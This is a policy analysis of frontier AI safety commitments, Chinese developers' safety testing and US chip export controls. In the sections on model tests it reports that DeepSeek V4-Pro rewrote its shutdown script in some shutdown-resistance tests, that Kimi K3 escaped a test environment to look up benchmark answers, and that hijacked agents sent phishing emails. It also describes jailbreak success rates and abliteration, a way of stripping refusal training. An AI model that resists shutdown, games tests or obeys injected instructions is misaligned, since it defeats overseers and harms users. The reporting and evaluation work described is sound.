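Google DeepMind and Meta published frameworks in February 2025 that also take other developers into account. Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This condition was broader than OpenAI's because it could apply even if no rival had released anything dangerous.

The wording of Meta's safety promise has a similar effect. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, such as a major biological attack. If a Chinese developer had already published a model with the same ability, Meta could argue that its own model was no longer unique, without invoking an exception or announcing that it was lowering its standards.

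An earlier promise is a simpler explanation than R1 for the timing of both frameworks, which appeared within weeks of the model's release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

### The case against conditional promises

The main objection is that conditional promises can lower standards step by step. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 80 on an imaginary 100-point scale, and another developer releases an equally dangerous model with safeguards scoring 30. OpenAI could then go as low as 31 if it met its other conditions. If a newcomer released a similar model with safeguards scoring 10, OpenAI could go down to 11. None of the four conditions would require it to return to 80 if the careless developers later improved.

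The limit on overall risk should prevent some of these steps, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition and has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic's second promise to delay has a related weakness, because one careless competitor close to a highly capable model is enough to cancel it. If one competitor has better safeguards, Anthropic only has to make an effort.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, raises a different concern, that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. GovAI still concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain promises it won't follow. A false promise could mislead people into joining the company, or governments into deciding they don't need to legislate.

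But a demanding promise can be useful even if a company might eventually break it. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It also believes the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Dropping the promise to pause removed some of that pressure before Anthropic had reached the safety levels it thought it couldn't handle alone.

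Anthropic hopes to replace the lost pressure with a public list of safety goals and reports on its models' risks every three to six months. GovAI welcomes both but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. By April 2026 Anthropic had started a set of ambitious security projects and finished an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards. These steps met two of its goals and were real progress, but they don't show that any model became safer.

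### What Anthropic did after dropping the promise

In November 2026, nine months after it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic revealed that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic was willing to wait longer if necessary. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

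A company can evidently slow down without a binding promise to do so. But outsiders can't hold Anthropic to a voluntary delay, and its reasons for this one may have been mixed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected Anthropic to lose its position because of the delay.

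Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says this is only sometimes true. He also argues that even the practices Anthropic holds up as an example are "woefully inadequate", so a race would still be unsafe if other companies copied them.

### Which rivals did the companies mean?

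Anthropic's policy refers throughout to "competitors" and "other AI developers", without naming China or any Chinese company. It comes closest to discussing an international race when it recommends that countries harmonize their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. It mentions foreign governments mainly as possible thieves of model weights. Anthropic didn't use Chinese developers to justify the new policy, although it was thinking about them at the time, since it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude in the same month that it published version 3.0.

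OpenAI's clause is equally general. The framework cites "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models" as one reason for the update. In April 2025, three months after R1, those labs would have included DeepSeek, but also xAI and others.

Amodei has been more specific outside the policy. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company that could build models at or near the frontier. In November 2026, he said a six-week delay was "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By then, the best Chinese open-weight model was also about three months behind on general tests, so he could have made the same point about Moonshot.

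China matters more in his argument against a full halt, which he rejects in the same essay partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Yet according to Mowshowitz, who agrees with him, he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic does blame Chinese competition for pressure on safety, but it uses that argument to support tighter export controls.

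Anthropic's risk reports could eventually show whether a Chinese rival influenced a decision. If the company decides that AI poses a high risk across the industry, it may still go ahead, partly on the grounds that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. It then has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors and how that comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the decision needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. An argument that relied on Moonshot or DeepSeek would have to appear in the report, though Anthropic could remove sensitive details from the public version.

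## How much do Chinese developers invest in safety?

Chinese developers publish too little to quantify their safety spending, but it appears to be low, especially on tests for dangerous capabilities. Outside testers have usually found their models easier to misuse than American ones, although some of these tests compared Chinese models without extra filters to American products that had them. Several companies did noticeably more on safety in autumn 2026. Thin profit margins explain only part of the shortfall, since Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, got almost the same safety score as the far smaller Z.ai.

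### What the companies disclose

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the models had results by launch day. The companies may have tested more than they published. They released about 95 models each on average, so many of the 857 are probably minor variants that wouldn't need their own full report.

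The Future of Life Institute graded three Chinese companies in its July 2026 index. The table compares them with three American ones.

| Company | Overall | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | C | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D− | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F | D− |
| xAI | F | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F |

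Z.ai and Alibaba came close to OpenAI on current harms, a category that includes privacy and results on standard safety tests. Both failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, and the institute called their reliance on government guidance about the most extreme risks "complete passivity".

The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, and Chinese companies have done more since then. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company, according to Thorbecke. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of V4-Pro. Around the start of December, it also published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures,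 including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

Information about safety staff is sparse. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey, which asks about safety teams. *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, noted in October that ByteDance had a new safety department. Concordia also counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Most of the research groups are at universities, so this growth is weak evidence about company budgets.

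### What Chinese rules require

Ng's *AI Policy in China* arranges the country's AI rules from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The main binding rule for chatbots took effect in August 2023. It requires a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government if the service could influence public opinion.

A national standard lists 31 risks to test for, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of privacy. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

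Companies spend money on these tests, which count as safety work in China. But the tests barely cover hacking, biological weapons or loss of control, and the 2023 rule exempts systems that a company develops without offering them to the public. A developer can therefore comply fully and still do little of the testing that the Future of Life Institute grades. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to the state's approach to AI.

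The government is paying more attention to other dangers:

- A binding rule on AI companions took effect on July 15, 2026, with tighter protection for children, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).
- The national standards committee for cybersecurity made the safety of AI agents one of its priorities for the year, as reported in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026).
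- In September the committee explicitly added loss of control to its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and not law.
- Officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI.

Not every institution ranks these dangers highly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered it unlikely in the near term. A state-led safety benchmark announced in July 2026 addresses more familiar problems, such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen's (2026) *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

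### The 2025 test of DeepSeek

In September 2025, the American government's testers at CAISI published the most quoted comparison of Chinese and American safeguards. They gave models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. R1-0528, an update of R1, was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested. It complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that conflicted with the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

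The American models CAISI tested were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Filters outside the model could have contributed to the lower compliance rate of the three closed models, but gpt-oss is open-weight. If the 8 percent is a simple average of all four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32 percent of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. Open weights alone therefore wouldn't explain DeepSeek's 94 percent.

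The American side had some advantage because OpenAI released its three models more than two months after R1-0528 came out. The evaluation also covered only one Chinese company, and CAISI had political instructions to assess "adversary" AI. CAISI faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, but some of that behavior might count as compliance under Chinese content rules.

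### Tests of 2026 models

American testers have since found stronger safeguards in at least one Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested models with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks was most effective against each model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests even with the jailbreak, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

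GLM-5.2's safeguards were much weaker when a request didn't sound malicious. It never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, although less often than the other Chinese models.

These safeguard tests favored the American models. CAISI tested them as the public receives them, with any filters their developers had added, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without such filters. That fairly tests what someone gets by downloading the weights, but it is a poor test of Z.ai's own service, which CAISI didn't use.

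Government testers at the UK AISI and the American CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. In their tests, K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so K3 might not succeed against a real company. Anzen Research cautions in an audit that some of K3's refusal scores partly reflect the filters of whichever company hosts it.

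In *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation from the research organization FAR.AI, attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's V4-Pro 98 to 100 percent of the time, even though the model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological and other attacks. A public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged. The model's open weights don't excuse this failure, because DeepSeek could have blocked that jailbreak on its own service.

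The most detailed test of a Chinese model by a Chinese organization is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek paid for it but could not revise or veto the findings, and the payment didn't depend on them. Concordia tested the August version of V4-Pro, with and without guardrails, for risks of cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, manipulation and loss of control. It found the August version substantially safer than the April one.

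Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses still lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, depending on the type of risk. In tests of whether it would resist shutdown, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Concordia advises caution about this result because the model often identified the scenario as a test.

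Concordia compared V4-Pro with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and one American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had released GPT-6 by the time the assessment appeared in late November. The finding that V4-Pro's dangerous capabilities are below those of the best closed models is probably right, but this comparison can't show how far below the current frontier they are.

State-affiliated Chinese testers have found serious problems too. In July 2025 the research academy CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) notes that CAICT's tests have identified high risks but that CAICT withholds most of the models' names. Anonymous results put little commercial pressure on developers because customers can't tell which models to avoid.

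### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing its weights in November 2026. The company had noticed that its models got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it trained them further. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept ordinary coding tasks.

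Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test based on real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin reported the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

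The scores of 90.5 and 81 percent come from two versions of the same model, and Moonshot released only the weaker one. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but canceled only a sixth of the improvement over K3. The released model is therefore still far more useful to an attacker than K3.

Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that would let AI do more in cyberattacks than it already could, which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. It says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the removal also kept the model below V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival it would otherwise have beaten. Outsiders can't check these comparisons because the test is private.

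The removal seems to have done Moonshot little commercial harm. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of AI coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. Moonshot also had reasons other than goodwill to act. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August after escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. According to Reuters, China proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware the week before the K3.1 Pro announcement. Moonshot had presumably prepared the training data before the proposal, but it may have expected tighter rules.

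### Why safeguards on open weights are hard to maintain

A company that runs its own model can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter what goes in and out, ban abusive customers and block new jailbreaks as they appear. Once someone downloads the weights, only the refusal training remains. The user can remove that too, either by training the model on examples of compliance or by abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and suppresses it. CAISI measured only how easily open-weight models could be misused through prompts, so it treats its results for them as a minimum.

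The developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, but some remedies still help:

- **Removing dangerous training data** leaves less for an attacker to unlock. The attacker can add such data back, but needs the material, the computing and some skill. Moonshot's results also show that much of a model's hacking ability can survive the removal.
- **Releasing weights in stages** gives testers time to find problems before copies spread. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 after conducting security reviews.
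- **Withholding some capabilities** keeps the most dangerous ones out of the public version. MiniMax says its M4 model broke modern encryption schemes and attacked the company's own systems during testing, so it limited the public release and offers the restricted capabilities to a few Chinese research institutions.
- **Adding guardrails** protects people who use the model through a responsible host, as Concordia's results show, but not against someone who runs it privately.

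### Is there money for safety?

China's price war began before R1, in May 2024, when DeepSeek priced its V2 model at 1 yuan, about 14 cents, per million input tokens. Within three weeks ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had announced low prices or made some models free. Alibaba cut the input price of one model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, so it would have needed 40 times as much input to earn the same revenue. Companies in this position have less money for everything, including safety.

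Basic safety tests are cheap to run, however. The government testers gave K3 ten attempts at the simulated network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens each. Even at K3's list price of $15 per million output tokens, all ten would have cost at most $15,000. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, and 1 percent of that would pay for 70 such tests. Building the test network, employing experts and running trials with human volunteers all cost more. Still, thin margins are a weak excuse for publishing no results from tests like this.

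Chinese developers have sources of money besides revenue. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion when it went public in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, which makes it easier to raise money. The House Homeland Security Committee calls the spread of Chinese open-weight models a deliberate state-backed strategy. If that is right, the Chinese government could also choose to pay for more safety work.

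Companies' priorities and the rules they face seem to explain Chinese developers' low safety scores better than a lack of money does, though this evidence covers only three companies. In the Future of Life Institute's index, where 4.0 is an A, Alibaba scored 0.87 despite its $53 billion investment plan, and Z.ai scored 0.88. DeepSeek, whose chief executive said money had never been its problem, scored 0.47. Alibaba and Z.ai did best on current harms, which overlap with what Chinese regulators check, and failed on tests for dangerous capabilities, which the rules barely require.

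Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), who attended Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, came to a similar view in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. They describe developers that treat safety as compliance and regulators that focus on content. They also suggest that chip shortages may leave less computing power for safety tests. This constraint is separate from thin margins, because charging more wouldn't help a company that can't buy enough chips.

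Thin margins probably matter more when safety means delaying or withholding a model. A developer with little revenue needs new releases to attract customers and investors, so a few months' delay could cost it far more than a round of tests. Keeping a model closed can be profitable, though. Alibaba has kept the stronger version of its latest flagship closed, which prevents anyone from stripping out its safeguards and also lets Alibaba charge for access. Outsiders can't tell how much safety concerns influenced that decision compared with commercial ones.

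## Do export controls buy time for safety work?

Export controls probably give American companies some extra time, but the companies decide whether to use it for safety work. The controls have left Chinese developers with far less computing power than American ones, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. The clearest case of a company using its lead for safety came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners because the model was so good at hacking. It isn't clear that the controls made that decision possible, and they don't slow a company's close American rivals.

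### The rules since October 2022

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, along with American equipment for making advanced chips. The ban covered only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used the H800 for V3. A year later the government removed the link-speed criterion, which extended the ban to these versions. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed but fast memory, which makes it much better at running models than at training them.

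| Date | What the United States did | Best Nvidia AI chip China could legally buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 | Banned the A100 and H100 | H800 |
| October 2023 | Banned the A800 and H800 | H20 |
| April 2025 | Required a license for the H20 | None without a license |
| August 2025 | Licensed the H20 for 15 percent of the revenue | H20 |
| January 2026 | Began to license the H200 case by case | H200, for approved buyers |
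| November 2026 | Required licenses for large data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies | H200, but Nvidia has stopped shipping it |

The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory. President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell it to China after a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and put a 25 percent tariff on chips passing through the United States on their way to China. Beijing then restricted imports to make its companies less dependent on American technology. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then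 stopped shipping them without explanation.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could also rent banned chips abroad, because American law controlled the sale of chips but not access to them over the internet. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said its new rule would stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a license if it knows a data center will use its chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

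BIS sets the limit at 12 million points of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips, a company with that many could repeat V3's training in about five months, but pre-training V4-Pro would take about 15 months. A company within the limit could therefore do research and train smaller models, but training a frontier model would be very slow. BIS counts linked data centers together, so a company can't legally avoid the limit by spreading one training run across several sites.

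Smuggling is the other way to get around the controls. As Anthropic notes in its 2028 paper, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Parekh writes that a crackdown about a year ago made renting the more popular route. The rental rule has already led Moonshot to drop a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia, but leasing through intermediaries is still possible.

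Controls on chipmaking machines are meant to stop China from making the chips it can't buy. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. The Netherlands and Japan restricted some less advanced machines in 2023. In December 2024 the United States also limited sales of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor.

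Congress may go further. The proposed MATCH Act would press allies to tighten their own limits on chipmaking equipment. The Dutch equipment maker ASML gets about a fifth of its net revenue from Chinese customers, and the Dutch government wants to decide for itself what Dutch companies export, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). A third, the Chip Security Act, is about tracking where chips end up.

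Congressional leaders planned to attach all three to the annual defense bill, and on December 3 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego considers the MATCH Act too broad and thinks it may have to wait until 2027.

### The argument for controls

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei (2025) disputed the claim that R1 had shown the controls to be useless. He argued that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost, as quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. He thought the normal fall in costs would predict roughly this result. He added that companies usually spend such savings on training a better model, so efficiency doesn't reduce their need for chips.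 He expected AI that surpasses almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips, which well-enforced controls could keep out of China's reach.

That essay is mostly about which countries will hold military and economic power. Anthropic's 2028 paper connects the lead to safety. Anthropic thinks the United States may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closes the loopholes and stops distillation. Anthropic argues that this lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. Developers need chips both to train models and to run the experiments that make training more efficient. As AI does more of the research, Anthropic expects a lead in computing to become a lead in methods too.

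Supporters of export controls also worry about how much computing power chip sales would give China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

A rough calculation shows how much of a lead computing alone could provide. It uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that training efficiency improves sixfold a year:

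months of lead = 12 × ln(computing advantage) ÷ ln(6)

| American advantage in computing | What it compares | Implied lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 times | A leading American developer and a Chinese one (Parrack's estimate) | 8 months |
| 11 times | The United States and China with tighter controls (a study Anthropic cites) | 16 months |
| 25 times | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 22 months |

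Anthropic's target is therefore plausible if Chinese developers have to rely on their own computing power. But the calculation assumes that both sides use the same share of their computing power on a given model. Final training runs use a small part of Anthropic's, so a Chinese company could make up some of the difference by concentrating its chips on one run. Published research and distillation would shorten the lead further.

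### The argument against controls

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite lesson from R1, suggesting that controls may speed up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use computing power more efficiently, while costing American companies sales. DeepSeek's methods fit this account, but companies can have other reasons to save computing power. OpenAI faced no chip ban and still used a sparse design like V3's for gpt-oss. DeepSeek's chief executive described the bans as a problem for his company.

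Another objection is that controls help Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Anthropic replies that Beijing started its main chip programs years before the controls. The controls may still have strengthened China's resolve to make its own chips, but Beijing's limits on H200 imports suggest that lifting the controls now wouldn't end that effort.

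Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticizes Anthropic's paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, mainly over timing. Controls slow China now, but they may also encourage it to build its own chip industry and supply chains, which would weaken later controls. That could be worthwhile if AI transforms military and economic power by 2028. Ding expects the change to take much longer, because armies and economies took decades to make full use of electricity. AI's rapid progress since he wrote in May 2026 doesn't refute his evidence, which is about how slowly people adopt an invention.

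Ding also doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites *Racing to the precipice*, but the passage he quotes is about adding teams to a race. In that paper's basic model, a larger lead allows more safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* would support him better, because in that paper a leader is more willing to slow down when its lead is small.

His warning that tighter controls would undermine cooperation with China is harder to dismiss. Governments might one day want to verify a safety agreement with hardware built into AI chips, which would be difficult if China used only its own chips. Beijing already treats the controls as hostile. In July 2026 it denounced the three measures before Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In the precipice model, the leader's safety level is its lead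 divided by the rival's enmity. If controls increased the lead by 50 percent but doubled the enmity, safety would fall by a quarter.

The Chinese government and Huawei tend to play down the effect of export controls, while Chinese AI developers complain about them. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Chinese technology leaders were more cautious in January 2026, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and didn't think imports would slow China's push for self-sufficiency.

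Most of these people have money at stake. Huawei sells the Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia wants to sell in China. Anthropic competes with the developers that export controls hold back, and Ding points out that several former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy now work at Anthropic.

### Comparing data centers and chips

The computing gap is large on every available measure. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers, and Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They conclude that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7 percent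 of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Their margin of error runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2.

According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data center in August 2024 was about the size of Huawei's Horinger site, and the record size has doubled every seven months since. China's largest sites are therefore more than two years behind. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

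Chip production shows a similar gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips would equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, and if it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The controls on memory and chipmaking machines therefore seem to matter a great deal, though they get less attention than the bans on Nvidia's chips. They also slow China's efforts to replace Nvidia's chips with its own. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korean companies.

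Part of China's AI chip shortage is its own government's choice. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong had about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

DeepSeek's experience shows how difficult the switch to Chinese chips has been. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported in 2025 that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that its models still ran mostly on Western hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

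That preference may matter less as Western chips become harder to get. DeepSeek reportedly plans a data center with 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Each is about half as fast as an H100, so together they would equal roughly 80,000 H100s, about the same as Horinger. They would take half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has already trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

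### The capability gap around each rule

If export controls widen the American lead, the gap between American and Chinese models should grow after the rules tighten. SCSP's figures, which use Epoch AI's index of general ability, allow a rough check, but they don't go back far enough to test the first ban, in October 2022.

| Change in the rules | Gap before | Gap after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023, ban on the H800 | 26 points (September 2023) | 3 points (January 2025) |
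| April 2025, license required for the H20 | 3 points (January 2025) | 9 points (November 2025) |
| January 2026, H200 sales allowed | 9 points (November 2025) | 5 points (July 2026) |

The gap shrank after the first of these changes, even though that change tightened the controls. It then moved as supporters of controls would predict, but the timing proves little. After the ban, DeepSeek could keep using the H800s it already had, so the 2023 rule couldn't have had its full effect by January 2025. Kimi K3, which narrowed the gap in 2026, owed more to rented chips than to the H200. Several major Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 H200s each by November.

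The rental rule should be a stronger test because it threatens computing that developers already use. But American companies began blocking distillation more aggressively two months before the rule. In October, also before the rule, DeepSeek researchers estimated that losing distillation alone could cause the nine-month gap that Parekh mentions. A gap of that size therefore wouldn't by itself show that the rule had worked.

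### A lead as a time budget

Suppose an American company has a six-month lead and spends three months on safety work between finishing a model and releasing it. How much of that lead it loses depends on whether its rival has to wait for the release.

| | Independent rival | Rival who learns from releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company finishes its model | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Company releases it | Month 3 | Month 3 |
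| Rival matches it | Month 6 | Month 9 |
| Lead left at release | 3 months | 6 months |

The delay halves the company's lead over the independent rival and does not change its lead over the other, although the company loses three months of sales in both cases.

This assumes the company keeps working on its next model during the delay. If it stops development too, the independent rival also gets three months closer to the company's best unreleased work. The rival that learns from the company's releases gains much less, because the next release also comes three months later.

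Once a company has used up its lead by pausing development, it can't pause again without falling behind. Two three-month pauses would use up a six-month lead over an independent rival, and four would use up a 12-month lead. To pause every year, the company needs a rival that consistently develops more slowly. If export controls held the rival to three-quarters of the company's normal speed, the company could pause for three months each year without losing ground, because both would make nine months of progress.

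American rivals limit the time American companies can spend on safety work more than Chinese rivals do. If OpenAI is two months behind Anthropic, a three-month delay would put Anthropic behind OpenAI, however far behind DeepSeek is. American companies could use a two-year lead over China for safety work only if they all slowed down.

### Has any company spent its lead on safety?

Anthropic had its Mythos model internally in February 2026, and in April it released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, under a program called Project Glasswing. The model was much better than earlier ones at exploiting software flaws, and the partners could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic says access to the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable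 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

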